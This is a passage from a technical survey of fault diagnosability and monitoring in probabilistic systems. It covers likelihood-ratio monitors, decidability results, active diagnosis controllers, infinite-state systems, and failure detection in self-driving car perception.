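The monitor can compare the two explanations with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the system has failed divided by its probability if the system is healthy. Each "b" multiplies the ratio by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each "a" multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. In natural logarithms, a "b" adds 1.099 and an "a" subtracts 0.251. After a failure, the average change per step is

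$$0.3 \ln 3 + 0.7 \ln \tfrac{7}{9} \approx 0.154.$$

On a healthy system the average change is −0.116, so the logarithm tends to fall, whereas on a failed system it tends to rise. A ratio of 1,000 has a logarithm of 6.91, and a failed system takes about 45 steps on average to reach it. The exact average is between 45 and 52, because the last "b" usually carries the ratio past 1,000. The earliest possible alarm comes after seven "b"s in a row.

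A monitor that raises the alarm when the likelihood ratio reaches 1,000 gives a false alarm on at most one healthy system in 1,000, however long it runs. Kiefer and Sistla (2016) prove this in *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains* by considering all the strings of observations at which the ratio first reaches 1,000. A failed system is at least 1,000 times as likely as a healthy one to produce each of these strings. No run can produce two of them, so their total probability is at most 1 on a failed system and therefore at most 1/1,000 on a healthy one.

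The odds of failure are the initial odds multiplied by the ratio. With even initial odds, a ratio of 1,000 gives a posterior of 0.999. If only one system in 1,000 fails, the same ratio gives a posterior of about 0.5. The monitor then needs a ratio of about a million to reach 0.999, which takes about 90 steps.

### Telling two chains apart

Kiefer and Sistla study this problem for hidden Markov chains, whose states the observer cannot see. A monitor receives one string of symbols from one of two known chains and must determine which one produced it. The chains are distinguishable if, for every ε > 0, some monitor raises an alarm with probability at least 1 − ε on the first chain and at most ε on the second.

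They prove that two chains are distinguishable exactly when their total variation distance is 1:

$$d(H_1, H_2) = \max_{E} \,\big|P_1(E) - P_2(E)\big| = 1,$$

where E ranges over sets of infinite observations. One direction is short. If a monitor with error ε exists, the set of observations on which it raises an alarm has probabilities that differ by at least 1 − 2ε, and this approaches 1 as ε shrinks. For the other direction, a distance of 1 means that some set E has probability 1 on one chain and 0 on the other. No monitor can check E directly, because it may depend on the whole infinite observation, but a long enough finite observation predicts membership in E as accurately as one wishes.

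In the example, E can be the set of strings in which the long-run share of "b"s is 0.3. A monitor that counts the "b"s in a hundred symbols and raises an alarm at 19 or more detects 99.5% of failed systems and gives a false alarm on 0.5% of healthy ones. Counting is not always enough, because some pairs of chains differ only in the order of their symbols.

Two chains can also differ without being distinguishable. Suppose the rates of 0.1 and 0.3 apply only to the first symbol, and both systems emit the same random symbols afterwards. The distance is 0.2, and watching the same run for longer does not help. If a failed system stays failed and each restart produces a new first symbol, restarting the system would help because the monitor could count how often that symbol is "b". Kiefer and Sistla point out that a monitor can tell apart any two chains that differ at all, given enough separate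 runs from the same starting state.

### Why this test is fast

In 2014, Chen and Kiefer published a polynomial-time algorithm that determines whether the distance between two chains is 1. According to the criterion behind it, which Lefaucheux quotes, the distance is below 1 exactly when, after some observation, one can choose probabilities for the states each chain could be in so that both chains give every future string the same probability. Some failed runs are then statistically indistinguishable from healthy runs.

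This is the case in the machine with random letters from the previous section. If the healthy machine is equally likely to be in Ha or Hb, its future output has the same probabilities as output from the failed state F, so the distance is below 1.

Testing for exact detection may require exponentially many belief sets, but comparing probabilities leads to linear equations, which computers solve efficiently. For two chains with n₁ and n₂ states, the algorithm solves n₁ linear programs (optimisation problems with linear constraints), each with n₁ + n₂ variables. If both chains have 100 states, it solves 100 programs with 200 variables each.

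The test shows that good monitors exist but doesn't produce one, so Kiefer and Sistla construct two kinds. The first reads a fixed number of symbols and picks the chain that was more likely to produce them. The second waits until the likelihood ratio passes a threshold, as in the example. It raises an alarm with probability one on a failed system, and its average wait grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Each time the permitted error ε is divided by 1,000, the average wait therefore grows by about the same number of steps.

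It is hard to bound the error of these monitors because a single symbol can reverse the evidence. In one of Kiefer and Sistla's examples, ten "a"s favour the first chain by 256 to 1, but a "b" straight afterwards changes this to 58 to 1 in favour of the second. They therefore analyse a substitute monitor, whose score changes by at most 1 after each block of symbols, and show that the likelihood monitor does nearly as well. If the two chains have m states in total, then after N blocks of m symbols the probability of a wrong answer is at most

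$$2\exp\left(-\frac{c^2 N}{18}\right).$$

Whatever the monitor has seen so far, the two chains' probabilities for some set of next blocks differ by at least the constant c > 0. In the example, c can be 0.2, and each chain needs two states because the states determine the symbols, so m is 4. With these values, the formula gives nearly 14,000 symbols to guarantee an error of 0.1%, although a direct calculation shows that 150 are enough. The formula is a poor guide to how long a monitor must watch, but it shows how the required number of symbols grows. Halving the difference between two similar rates makes the monitor wait about four times as long, and Kiefer and Sistla prove that this growth is unavoidable in a symmetric example.

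### Monitoring a single system

A monitor usually watches one system that may or may not fail. Every run of a finite Markov chain eventually enters a part of the chain and stays there. Kiefer and Sistla label each such part good or bad. The system is monitorable if, for every ε > 0, some monitor raises an alarm with probability at least 1 − ε on bad runs and below ε on good ones.

Splitting the system into two chains reduces this problem to the previous one. One chain behaves like the original system on its bad runs, and the other behaves like it on its good runs. The system is monitorable exactly when the distance between these chains is 1, so the polynomial-time test applies. A 2011 paper by Sistla, Žefran and Feng had wrongly claimed that monitorability was undecidable for finite systems, meaning that no algorithm could decide it for every model. The same paper proposed a stricter property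 called strong monitorability, and deciding whether a system has it is PSPACE-complete.

Bertrand, Haddad and Lefaucheux independently used the distance test for AA-diagnosability in *Accurate approximate diagnosability of stochastic systems* (2016). The test uses a twin construction to find every pair of a failed state and a healthy state that the system could reach with the same observation. It keeps only the pairs whose healthy state is in a part of the model that the system never leaves and never fails in. The system is AA-diagnosable exactly when the distance between the futures of the two states is 1 for every remaining pair.

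In the machine with random letters, one such pair is (F, Ha). The next symbol is always "a" from Ha but only half the time from F, and after that the two states behave alike. The distance between them is 1/2, so the test correctly rejects the machine. Checking pairs of states is enough here because each comparison covers every possible future of both states, whereas the earlier tests compared individual runs.

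A system can pass the test without giving the monitor any evidence. In Huang's system with rounds, every machine eventually fails with probability one, so the model has no part where a machine stays healthy forever, and the test has no pair to compare. The system therefore passes, even though its alarm depends only on how much time has elapsed.

*Diagnosability of labeled $\mathfrak{D_p}$ automata* (2021) cites a paper whose title describes verifying AA-diagnosability as PSPACE-hard. Unless PSPACE equals polynomial time, this claim and the polynomial-time result can both be true only if they concern different versions of the property, and the versions do differ in difficulty.

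### A fixed threshold and a common delay

Instead of asking for errors as small as desired, a user might choose a fixed limit, such as 1%. A user might also want one delay that works for all failed runs. The 2016 paper determines which combinations an algorithm can check:

| Permitted error | Delay may depend on the failed run | One delay for all failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| None (A-diagnosability) | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
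| Up to a fixed limit, such as 1% | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| As small as desired (AA-diagnosability) | Polynomial time | Undecidable |

A fixed limit on error is harder to check than the stricter demand that the error become arbitrarily small. A system that passes the AA test satisfies every fixed limit, so the difficult cases are all systems that fail it. In these systems, the posterior does not approach 1 on some of the failed runs, and whether it ever gets high enough to meet the limit depends on its exact values.

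For example, if only the first symbol differs between the healthy and the failed system, the posterior stays at 0.75 after a "b" and at about 0.44 after an "a". An algorithm can compare these two numbers with any limit. But a larger model can produce infinitely many values that approach the limit, and no algorithm can always determine whether enough of them pass it. The AA test avoids this problem because it only has to determine whether the evidence keeps accumulating.

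The common delay in the table is stricter than the one in the 2005 definitions, which started at the failure. Haddad applies it to every failed run, including runs that have already continued for some time after the failure. In effect, it limits how much longer the user must wait, whatever the monitor has seen so far.

For A-diagnosability in a finite model, such an answer always exists, as the earlier proof with blocks of k steps shows. But probabilistic evidence can mislead the monitor, and new evidence must then outweigh it. If the failed system in the example emits 1,000 "a"s in a row and then only "b"s, it takes 229 "b"s before the posterior passes 1/2. Longer strings of "a"s require more "b"s, so no common delay exists. This hardly matters to a user who starts counting at the failure, because a failed system is extremely unlikely to emit 1,000 "a"s in a row.

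Haddad proves that the common delay is undecidable with probabilistic automata, which read a string and accept it with some probability. No algorithm can determine whether a given automaton accepts some string with probability above 1/2. Haddad builds a system that first imitates such an automaton and then switches to a phase in which every symbol from a failed system doubles the odds of failure. If some string has an acceptance probability above 1/2, the system can repeat it during the first phase until a failed run looks almost certainly healthy, and the second phase may then have to last arbitrarily long. If no such string exists, the odds against failure are at most three to one when the second phase starts, so nine more symbols from a failed system always bring the posterior probability of failure above 99%.

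A monitor for A-diagnosability needs only finitely many memory states, but Haddad notes that one that is allowed a small chance of error may need infinitely many. In the example, the monitor has to keep a running score with no upper or lower limit. This is rarely a problem in practice, since a computer can store the score as a single number.

### Skipping observations

Monitoring slows a program down, so developers usually switch it off in finished products. Grigore and Kiefer (2018), in *Selective Monitoring*, ask how many observations a monitor can skip without reducing its chance of reaching a decision. Their monitor may declare a run faulty or correct only when the opposite verdict has probability zero. It keeps count of the observations it skips.

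A monitor can skip many symbols if a failure leaves permanent evidence. The three-state machine from earlier emits "c" forever soon after a failure, so a monitor that reads every thousandth symbol still detects every failure, but later. If a failed machine instead emits a single "b" and then looks healthy forever, the monitor must read the symbol at the step where the "b" could appear.

Grigore and Kiefer call a monitor confused if it might never reach a decision even if it reads every symbol from now on. To stay as likely to decide as a monitor that reads everything, a selective monitor must read the next symbol whenever skipping it could cause confusion. Checking for confusion takes at most polynomial memory. If a monitor that reads everything reaches a decision with probability one, some selective monitor needs only a finite number of observations on average, but no algorithm can determine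 in general whether this average can be below a given number.

The problem becomes easy when each symbol identifies the current state of the chain. Suppose a program reports steps 1 to 10 in order, then "success" or "error", and then "end" forever. The monitor can skip the first ten symbols but must read the eleventh, because only "end" follows either outcome. Grigore and Kiefer prove that waiting until the last safe moment is optimal or nearly optimal for all such chains, and that a polynomial-time algorithm can find the right moments. They tried the method on 11 of the most copied Java projects on GitHub, and it halved the number of observations on average.

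A monitor that uses likelihood ratios can skip symbols too, but skipping makes it slower. In the example with rates of 0.1 and 0.3, a monitor that reads every tenth symbol still needs about 45 readings on average, which now take about 450 steps.

### When the probabilities are wrong

The waiting policies for these Java programs depend only on which transitions are possible, as A-diagnosability does in a finite model, whereas a likelihood ratio also requires the correct probabilities.

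Suppose that healthy systems in the example really emit "b" with probability 0.2, but the monitor still assumes 0.1. On a healthy system, the average change in the logarithm of the ratio is now

$$0.2 \ln 3 + 0.8 \ln \tfrac{7}{9} \approx +0.019.$$

The ratio therefore grows on healthy systems as well. It reaches 1,000 with probability one, after about 370 steps on average, so every healthy system eventually sets off a false alarm. The change from reliable to useless happens at a true rate of about 0.186, but the error rate rises well before that:

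| True rate of "b" on healthy systems | Average change per step | Healthy systems with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, as assumed | −0.116 | At most 0.1% |
| 0.15 | −0.049 | At most 7.5% |
| 0.2 | +0.019 | All |

A wrong assumption about how failed systems behave causes missed detections instead. If a failed system emits "b" with probability 0.15 rather than the assumed 0.3, the monitor raises an alarm on at most 7.5% of failures and never detects the rest.

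The distance test would not reveal either mistake, because it shows only that a good monitor exists, and the engineer has built a different one. Rates of 0.2 and 0.3 also give a distance of 1, so the systems remain distinguishable. A monitor with the correct rates would need about 245 steps on average to reach a ratio of 1,000.

A correct average rate is not enough either. Suppose a healthy system emits "b" at 10% of its steps, as assumed, but in bursts of ten at random times. The ratio passes 1,000 if the first burst comes after at most 16 "a"s, which happens about 17% of the time. The calculation assumes that successive symbols are independent, and an engineer who measured only the overall rate would not notice that they aren't.

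One remedy is to assume a less favourable healthy rate than the measured one. If the monitor assumes 0.2, each "b" multiplies the ratio by 1.5 and each "a" by 0.875. For a true healthy rate q, the average factor per step is then

$$1.5q + 0.875(1-q),$$

which is at most 1 whenever q is at most 0.2. This is enough to keep the probability of a false alarm below 1 in 1,000, even if q changes from step to step. The engineer no longer has to know the healthy rate exactly, only that it never exceeds 0.2, whatever the system has emitted before. In exchange, the average wait after a failure rises from about 45 steps to about 245. Bursts still break the guarantee, because within a burst the next symbol is certain to be "b". When engineers estimate the rate from data, they therefore need evidence that the upper limit also holds under the conditions in which the monitor will run.

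## When detection is not guaranteed, 2014 to 2018

If a system is not A-diagnosable, a monitor may still detect nearly all of its failures, or none. Researchers have worked out how to measure the share detected, and when a controller can raise that share to one by restricting the system's behavior.

### The share of failures that a monitor detects

Consider a machine with three states:

| State | "a" | "b" | "s" | Hidden failure |
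|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, healthy | 0.98, stays in 0 | never | 0.01, stays in 0 | 0.01, moves to 1 |
| 1, failed | 0.6, stays in 1 | 0.3, stays in 1 | 0.1, moves to 2 | – |
| 2, failed and silent | 0.99, stays in 2 | never | 0.01, stays in 2 | – |

The symbol "s" could stand for a restart after which the fault no longer shows. A healthy machine can emit any string of "a"s and "s"s, so a sound monitor has to wait for a "b" before reporting a failure. It detects the failure only if the machine emits "b" before its first restart.

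Let x be the probability that the monitor ever detects a failure. With probability 0.3 the next step reveals it, and with probability 0.6 the machine emits "a" and is back where it was. Therefore

$$x = 0.3 + 0.6x,$$

which gives x = 0.75. The machine is not A-diagnosable, but the monitor detects three failures in four.

*Diagnosability Degree of Stochastic Discrete Event Systems* defines a degree for each delay k and a limiting degree:

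$$\Delta_k = \Pr(\text{detection within } k \text{ steps} \mid \text{failure}), \qquad \Delta_\infty = \lim_{k\to\infty} \Delta_k.$$

For the three-state machine, Δₖ is 0.75 × (1 − 0.6ᵏ). It is 0.3 after one step, 0.69 after five and 0.745 after ten, so watching for longer adds little. The monitor takes 2.5 steps on average to detect the failures it catches. A signal with a rate of 0.3 would normally take 3.3 steps, but here the machine often restarts before a slower signal appears, and the average excludes those failures.

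Another possible measure of the degree is the share of failures that the monitor is guaranteed to detect within some fixed delay. That share is zero for the three-state machine, because a failed machine may emit "a" for any length of time. A degree is hard to interpret without its definition, since an example system in the 2017 paper scores 1/2 by this measure, 3/4 if one counts the failures detected within two steps, and 1 if one counts all failures that are eventually detected.

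The degree also depends on the exact rates. If restarts in state 1 become twice as common and "a" becomes correspondingly less common, the degree falls from 0.75 to 0.6.

For a larger system, the calculation uses one unknown for each pair of a state and a belief set, and one linear equation for each unknown. A standard method solves the equations in time proportional to the cube of the number of pairs, but that number can be exponential in the size of the model. No method can compute the degree in polynomial time for every finite system unless PSPACE equals P, because the degree is 1 exactly when the system is A-diagnosable.

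Bazille and colleagues found two ways to shrink the calculation. One is to merge all failed states, in the model from which the engineer builds the monitor, into a single state that can emit anything. The monitor raises its alarm when no healthy run matches the observations, and merging failed states leaves the healthy runs unchanged, so the alarms stay the same even though the merged model may not be diagnosable. For the earlier machine with 32 states, merging reduces the number of belief sets from more than a billion to three.

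The other way is to drop a healthy state from the belief set if, with probability one, its runs will eventually stop matching the failed run. The twin construction finds many, but not all, of these states in polynomial time. Dropping them doesn't change the probability of detection, but it makes detection appear to come earlier than it does, so an engineer who needs the average delay must keep them.

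### Restricting the system so that failures show

Only the restart lets the three-state machine hide a failure. A controller that forbids restarts would therefore raise the degree to 1.

*Active diagnosis for probabilistic systems* (Bertrand, Fabre and colleagues, 2014) studies controllers of this kind. The controller makes choices to help the monitor, whereas Huang's schedulers may work against it, and it receives only the monitor's observations. After each observation, it chooses, possibly at random, which controllable events to allow until the next observation. It cannot block the other events, and it must always leave the system at least one possible next event.

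The model gives each event a weight instead of a probability, and the allowed events share the probability in proportion to their weights. In state 1 the weights of "a", "b" and "s" are 6, 3 and 1. If the controller forbids "s", the probability of "b" rises from 0.3 to 1/3, and the monitor detects every failure with probability one, after three steps on average.

Bertrand and colleagues require the earlier guarantee IA, which is somewhat stronger than A-diagnosability because healthy runs, too, must have probability zero of staying ambiguous forever. This extra condition adds nothing for the three-state machine, because every such machine eventually fails.

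If any controller achieves this, then one exists that uses only the current belief set. Its existence depends only on which events are possible, not on the weights. To find it, the engineer can start from the earlier monitor for IA, which resolves an ambiguity whenever its set of healthy states or its set of older failed states becomes empty. The controller has to make this happen repeatedly.

The algorithm starts with all belief sets as candidates. It discards a belief set if the controller cannot keep a chance of settling the current doubt without risking a step to a discarded belief set. Discarding one belief set may disqualify others, so the algorithm repeats the check until nothing changes. If the initial belief set remains, the controller can pick at random among the choices that are sure to lead only to remaining belief sets. It then always has some chance of settling the doubt, which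 in a finite model again means that it settles the doubt with probability one.

The search takes exponential time. Bertrand and colleagues prove that the problem is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time, so it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

Like the monitor in an earlier example, the controller may have to remember the last n letters. In one system, it must forbid either "c" or "d", whichever would permanently hide a possible failure, and that depends on the letter n places back.

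*Active diagnosis for probabilistic systems* treats the system as a single list of states, whereas Hu, Miao and colleagues (2025) study systems built from modules in *Active Prognosis and Diagnosis of Modular Discrete-Event Systems*. They leave out probabilities and require L-diagnosability, so none of their controllers could help the three-state machine, which may emit "a" forever after a failure. To restrict the system as little as possible, they compute the largest set of runs that a controller can permit while keeping the system diagnosable.

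There may be no largest diagnosable set of runs. If a failed run and a healthy run produce the same observations, the system is diagnosable when restricted to either run alone, but not when the controller permits both. Hu and colleagues avoid this by requiring the controller to permit all or none of the runs in any group that produces the same observations. Combining two diagnosable sets that meet this condition always gives another diagnosable set, so there is a largest one.

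For a system with n states, their algorithm takes time on the order of 2ⁿ × n², which makes it impractical for systems with many modules. Hu and colleagues therefore give conditions under which an engineer can compute a separate controller for each module from that module's model alone. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so when they fail, good controllers may still exist that this method won't find.

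### Controllers that cause the failure they detect

A controller can make detection trivial by breaking the system. Suppose we add a command to the running example that overloads the machine, so that a healthy machine fails and a failed one stays failed. After the command, the belief set is {F}, and an alarm is correct on every machine. The controller meets the definition of active diagnosis even though it leaves every machine failed.

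Bertrand and colleagues rule this out by requiring safe active diagnosis, in which the controlled system must be diagnosable, as before, and must also have a positive probability of never failing. This is a weak form of safety, since a controller under which only one machine in a million never fails also satisfies it, but it makes the problem much harder.

Their example, which they describe only with letters, shows why and is easiest to picture as a stress test. The machine fails with probability 1/2 at its first step, which is hidden. At each later step, the controller chooses whether to wait or to test. Testing a failed machine makes it emit "c" at the next step, which reveals the failure. A healthy machine is either hot or cool. It starts hot, and each wait cools it with probability 1/2. Testing a cool machine makes it hot again, but testing a hot machine breaks it. The controller cannot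 observe the temperature, and a machine that breaks looks like any other until the next test.

The controller can never stop testing, because its last test might have broken the machine. But each test risks breaking a healthy machine, which is still hot with probability 2⁻ʷ if the controller waits w steps before the test. With a fixed wait of ten steps, one test in 1,024 breaks a healthy machine, and after 710 tests more than half of the machines that were healthy at the start have failed. In the long run they all fail, so any fixed wait violates the safety condition, however long it is.

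The solution is to wait longer before each test than before the last. If the waits are w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, a machine that is healthy at the start survives all the tests with probability

$$(1-2^{-w_1})\,(1-2^{-w_2})\,(1-2^{-w_3})\cdots$$

For waits of 1, 2, 3, … steps this is about 0.29, and for waits of 7, 8, 9, … steps it is about 0.98. The monitor still detects every failure, since another test always follows, but detection takes longer and longer. A machine that breaks during the thousandth test goes unnoticed for more than a thousand steps.

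A controller that looks only at the belief set cannot do this. After any number of waits, the belief set contains the hot, cool and failed states, so the controller cannot tell whether it has waited once or a hundred times. It can test with some fixed probability at each step, but then the risk of breaking a healthy machine doesn't shrink. Any controller with finite memory also fails, because it cannot keep lengthening its waits forever.

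Bertrand and colleagues use this example to show that safe active diagnosis is undecidable. They replace the hot and cool states with two copies of an arbitrary machine that the controller steers without seeing anything. A test is safe only if this machine has visited one of certain marked states since the previous test. The controller can therefore diagnose safely if and only if it can steer the machine to visit marked states infinitely often with positive probability. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can decide this for every machine.

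An algorithm can decide whether some controller makes the system diagnosable, and whether some controller gives healthy runs a positive probability, but no algorithm can decide whether one controller does both. The combined problem becomes decidable if the engineer considers only controllers that rely on the belief set, because an algorithm can check every way of assigning allowed choices to belief sets on a finite graph. This search would reject the stress-test machine, even though a safe controller exists for it.

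### What unbounded memory changes

A controller that keeps lengthening its waits needs an unbounded counter. If a system also has an unbounded counter, much of what is true of finite models no longer applies.

Recall the failed machine that emits "b" with probability 1/(n + 1)² at step n and escapes detection half the time. The chance that it has not yet emitted "b" after N steps is

$$\prod_{n=1}^{N}\left(1-\frac{1}{(n+1)^2}\right) = \frac{N+2}{2(N+1)}.$$

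This is already down to 0.55 after nine steps, so nearly all of the detections come early. Now let the probability at step n be 1/(n + 1) instead. The chance of no "b" becomes

$$\prod_{n=1}^{N}\left(1-\frac{1}{n+1}\right) = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{3}\cdots\frac{N}{N+1} = \frac{1}{N+1},$$

which goes to zero, so detection has probability one. It is slow, however. A 99% chance of detection takes 99 steps and a 99.9% chance takes 999, compared with 44 and 66 steps in the running example. The average wait is infinite.

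In general, detection has probability one if the chances at the individual steps add up to infinity, and less than one if their sum is finite. Both machines can do the same things at every step, so the guarantee depends on the values of the probabilities, unlike in a finite model.

A machine can behave like this even if its probabilities stay constant over time. Suppose a server fails at the start with probability 1/2 and then receives a job. At every later step, a new job arrives with probability p or one leaves with probability 1 − p, and the monitor sees arrivals and departures. When the queue is empty, a healthy server reports "empty" and a failed one reports "reset". The monitor therefore detects the failure if and when the queue empties.

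| Probability p of an arrival | Probability of detection | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 5 steps |
| 0.49 | 1 | 50 steps |
| 0.5 | 1 | infinite |
| 0.51 | 0.96 | – |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | – |

If p is above 1/2, the queue may grow forever, and the probability that it ever runs out is (1 − p)/p. Whether the monitor detects every failure therefore depends on whether the arrival rate is above or below 1/2. If the rate is very close to 1/2, no measurement can show which side it is on, but the monitor then misses few failures.

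### Which infinite systems an algorithm can check

Bertrand, Haddad and Lefaucheux (2016), in *Diagnosis in Infinite-State Probabilistic Systems*, examine which of the earlier guarantees an algorithm can still test. One of their examples is another server, which collects a batch of jobs and then works through them, but may fail at any job and drop the rest. The monitor sees a job leave the queue in either case, and only the final report of "empty" or "reset" shows whether the server failed. A failure with a thousand jobs left stays hidden for a thousand steps, so no fixed delay is long enough to guarantee detection, although only about one batch in a million has more than twenty jobs.

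They first restate the guarantees as conditions on single runs. FF, under which failed but still ambiguous runs become ever less likely, holds exactly when there is zero probability that, from some moment on, the run has failed and some healthy run always matches its observations. This is true of infinite systems too. They find a similar condition for IA, provided that each state has only finitely many possible next steps. This condition uses the earliest moment at which a failure could have happened, given the observations. IA fails if, with positive probability, this moment eventually stops changing and some healthy run always matches the observations.

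FA requires the probability of an ambiguous observation to go to zero. Bertrand and colleagues prove that no condition of the same form can express FA. The harmonic sum from the shrinking-chance example suggests why. If the observation at step n is ambiguous with probability 1/n, independently of the other steps, then FA holds, yet almost every run is ambiguous infinitely often. If the probability is instead 1/2 at every step, almost every run is still ambiguous infinitely often, but FA does not hold.

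They use pushdown systems to obtain algorithms. A pushdown system has finitely many states and a stack of unlimited height. It can add a symbol to the top of its stack or remove one, and its next step may depend on its state and the top symbol. The queues above are stacks of this kind, with one symbol for each job. The algorithm depends on whether the monitor can follow the height of the stack.

| System | Testing FF, IF or IA |
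|---|---|
| Finitely many states | PSPACE-complete |
| Stack whose height the monitor can follow | Decidable with exponential memory, and EXPTIME-hard |
| Stack whose height may be hidden | Undecidable |

In the middle case, called a visibly pushdown system, the monitor can observe every addition to the stack and every removal, but may not be able to identify the symbol involved. All runs that match the observations therefore have stacks of the same height, so the monitor can use a single stack to represent them all. Each level of that stack records the possible symbols at that height and whether they belong to healthy or failed runs. Combining this monitor with the system gives a pushdown system that may be exponentially larger than the original. An earlier algorithm by Etessami and Yannakakis can check whether a condition on the combined system's runs has probability zero, using memory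 polynomial in that larger size.

If the system can add or remove stack symbols unobserved, the matching runs may have stacks of different heights, so a single stack can no longer represent them all. Bertrand and colleagues prove undecidability by encoding the Post correspondence problem, which asks whether pairs of words from a given list can be lined up so that the first words and the second words spell the same string. The result holds even for systems whose stack switches between growing and shrinking only a limited number of times.

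Real machines have finite memory, so an engineer could limit the length of the queue. Detection would then have probability one again, but it could take a very long time. Suppose the server with p = 0.6 turns new jobs away once it holds 100. The model is now finite, so the queue is certain to empty eventually. In the third of failures where the queue fills up before it empties, the average wait is about 6 × 10¹⁸ steps, or nearly 200,000 years at a million steps per second.

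## Vehicle perception and learned monitors, 2019 to 2025

The guarantees so far all start from a model that lists what a healthy system can and cannot do. Nobody has such a model for the software a self-driving car uses to recognise its surroundings, because it contains neural networks whose output depends on whatever is on the road. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2023), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, avoid needing one by treating each part of the software as a black box and comparing the outputs of different parts.

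### Comparing the sensors with each other

They describe a perception system as a set of modules that produce outputs. For example, one module lists the obstacles it finds in the camera image, another lists those it finds with lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and a fusion module merges the two lists. Each module and each output has failure modes, meaning specific ways it can go wrong. The camera module may receive an image unlike anything in its training data, and its list may then omit a pedestrian. In most of these failures, the software runs as its programmers intended but gives a wrong answer.

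A diagnostic test checks certain failure modes and returns "pass" or "fail". A typical test compares two lists of obstacles and fails if they disagree, which shows that at least one list is wrong but not which one. The diagnostic graph links each test to the failure modes it checks. It can also contain background knowledge, such as the rule that a wrong output implies a faulty module. The monitor must infer from the test results which failure modes are active.

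Take the three modules above with two tests, one between lidar and camera and one between camera and fusion. For simplicity, count each module and its output as one part, and assume that the fused list can be right even when its inputs are wrong. If a test fails whenever at least one of its two parts is faulty, the results are as follows:

| Faulty parts | Lidar–camera test | Camera–fusion test |
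|---|---|---|
| None | pass | pass |
| Lidar only | fail | pass |
| Fusion only | pass | fail |
| Camera only | fail | fail |
| Any two, or all three | fail | fail |

If at most one part is faulty, the test results identify it. Without that limit, two failed tests have five possible explanations, and the monitor can detect only that something is wrong.

Antonante and colleagues call a diagnostic graph κ-diagnosable if the test results always identify the exact set of active failure modes, provided that no more than κ are active. Equivalently, two different sets of at most κ failure modes can never produce the same results. The small graph is 1-diagnosable. (They count a module and its output separately, so in their version of this example the limit is two.)

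### How many faults the tests can separate

The value of κ depends on how reliable the tests are. Two detectors trained on similar data may make the same mistake, and a test that compares them will then pass. If lidar and camera both miss a pedestrian and only the fused list is right, the small graph shows a pass and a fail, just as it would if only fusion were faulty.

Antonante and colleagues define three kinds of test, and all three pass when nothing in their scope is faulty. The last column gives κ for the graph in their experiments, which has 16 failure modes and 18 tests.

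| Kind of test | Some of the checked failure modes active | All of them active | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | fail | fail | 5 |
| Weak-OR | fail | pass or fail | 3 |
| Weaker-OR | pass or fail | pass or fail | 0 |

For Weak-OR tests that each check two failure modes, they take a criterion from earlier work on multiprocessor computers, whose processors test one another. A graph with N failure modes is κ-diagnosable if it meets three conditions:

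- κ is at most (N − 1)/2.
- Every failure mode is in the scope of at least κ tests.
- For every whole number q from 0 to κ − 1, any set of N − 2κ + q failure modes shares tests with more than q failure modes outside the set.

The first condition is that most of the parts work correctly. Suppose that two of four detectors make the same mistake. The detectors in each pair then agree with each other but disagree with the other pair, and the results do not show which pair is right. The second condition ensures that tests can identify a faulty part even when some of its neighbours are also faulty. If tests compare a part with only two others and both are faulty, the results may not show whether the first part is faulty too. The third condition extends this idea from single parts to groups.

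With Weaker-OR tests, κ is 0 because a single fault may leave every test passing. These tests are the easiest to build, and Antonante and colleagues assume them for the deterministic monitor in their experiments. That monitor therefore has no guarantee under this theory, although it may still do well in practice.

### One moment or a whole run

This kind of diagnosability concerns a single moment, whereas L- and A-diagnosability concern runs. If κ is at least 1, the monitor detects any set of up to κ faults immediately, because their test results always differ from those of a healthy system. It also identifies the faults, which the earlier guarantees do not require. However, the guarantee assumes that at most κ failure modes are active together, and someone has to justify that limit, since fog or an unfamiliar animal can affect several detectors at once.

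The two notions can give different results for the same system. As a diagnostic graph, the running example has one failure mode and one test, which fails when the system emits "b". A failed system emits "b" at only 10% of steps, so this is a Weaker-OR test and κ is 0. Yet the system is A-diagnosable, because the fault persists and the test repeats at every step. Conversely, a monitor that needs time to collect evidence can miss a fault that lasts only one moment, while a graph with κ of at least 1 guarantees that the tests expose the fault at that moment.

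Antonante and colleagues can also stack the graphs of several consecutive moments and add tests between them, such as a check that an obstacle does not vanish from one moment to the next. They prove that the stack's κ is at least the smallest κ of its layers, so stacking does no harm, but the result does not give a detection delay. The theorem counts a fault once for every moment it is active, so a fault that lasts ten moments counts as ten.

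### Finding the likeliest faults

The deterministic algorithm looks for the smallest set of active failure modes that could explain the test results. After two failed tests in the small graph, it identifies the camera as faulty, since any other explanation needs at least two faulty parts. With Weaker-OR tests, the algorithm ignores every "pass" because a pass doesn't rule out any failure mode.

Their probabilistic algorithm allows for tests that miss faults or give false alarms. In the simplest model, called Noisy-OR, each active failure mode i has its own chance $p_{d,i}$ of making the test fail, and each inactive one has a chance $p_{a,i}$ of causing a false alarm. The test passes only if none of them makes it fail:

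$$\Pr(\text{pass}) = \prod_{i\ \text{active}} (1-p_{d,i}) \prod_{i\ \text{inactive}} (1-p_{a,i}).$$

If a test covers two failure modes, each with a detection probability of 0.9 and a false-alarm probability of 0.02, it passes with probability 0.96 when neither is active, 0.098 when one is and 0.01 when both are. The algorithm combines these probabilities with the prior probability of each failure mode in a factor graph, and searches for the most probable set of active failure modes.

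In the Noisy-OR model, a second fault always makes a test less likely to pass. But when two detectors miss the same object, the second fault makes the test pass. An engineer who expects shared mistakes would need a different model of the test, which the framework allows. A third family of algorithms uses neural networks that learn from labelled examples which failure modes are associated with which test results.

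For any of these algorithms, Antonante and colleagues bound the average number of mistakes, where a mistake is a failure mode with the wrong status. Let ĥ be the average on m independent samples that played no part in training. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true average is at most

$$\hat h + N\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

On 165 test samples, the factor graph makes an average of 0.39 mistakes per sample in detecting the twelve failure modes of the outputs. At 95% confidence, the second term adds 1.27, so the guarantee is an average of at most 1.66 mistakes per sample. Reducing the added term to 0.1 would take about 27,000 samples.

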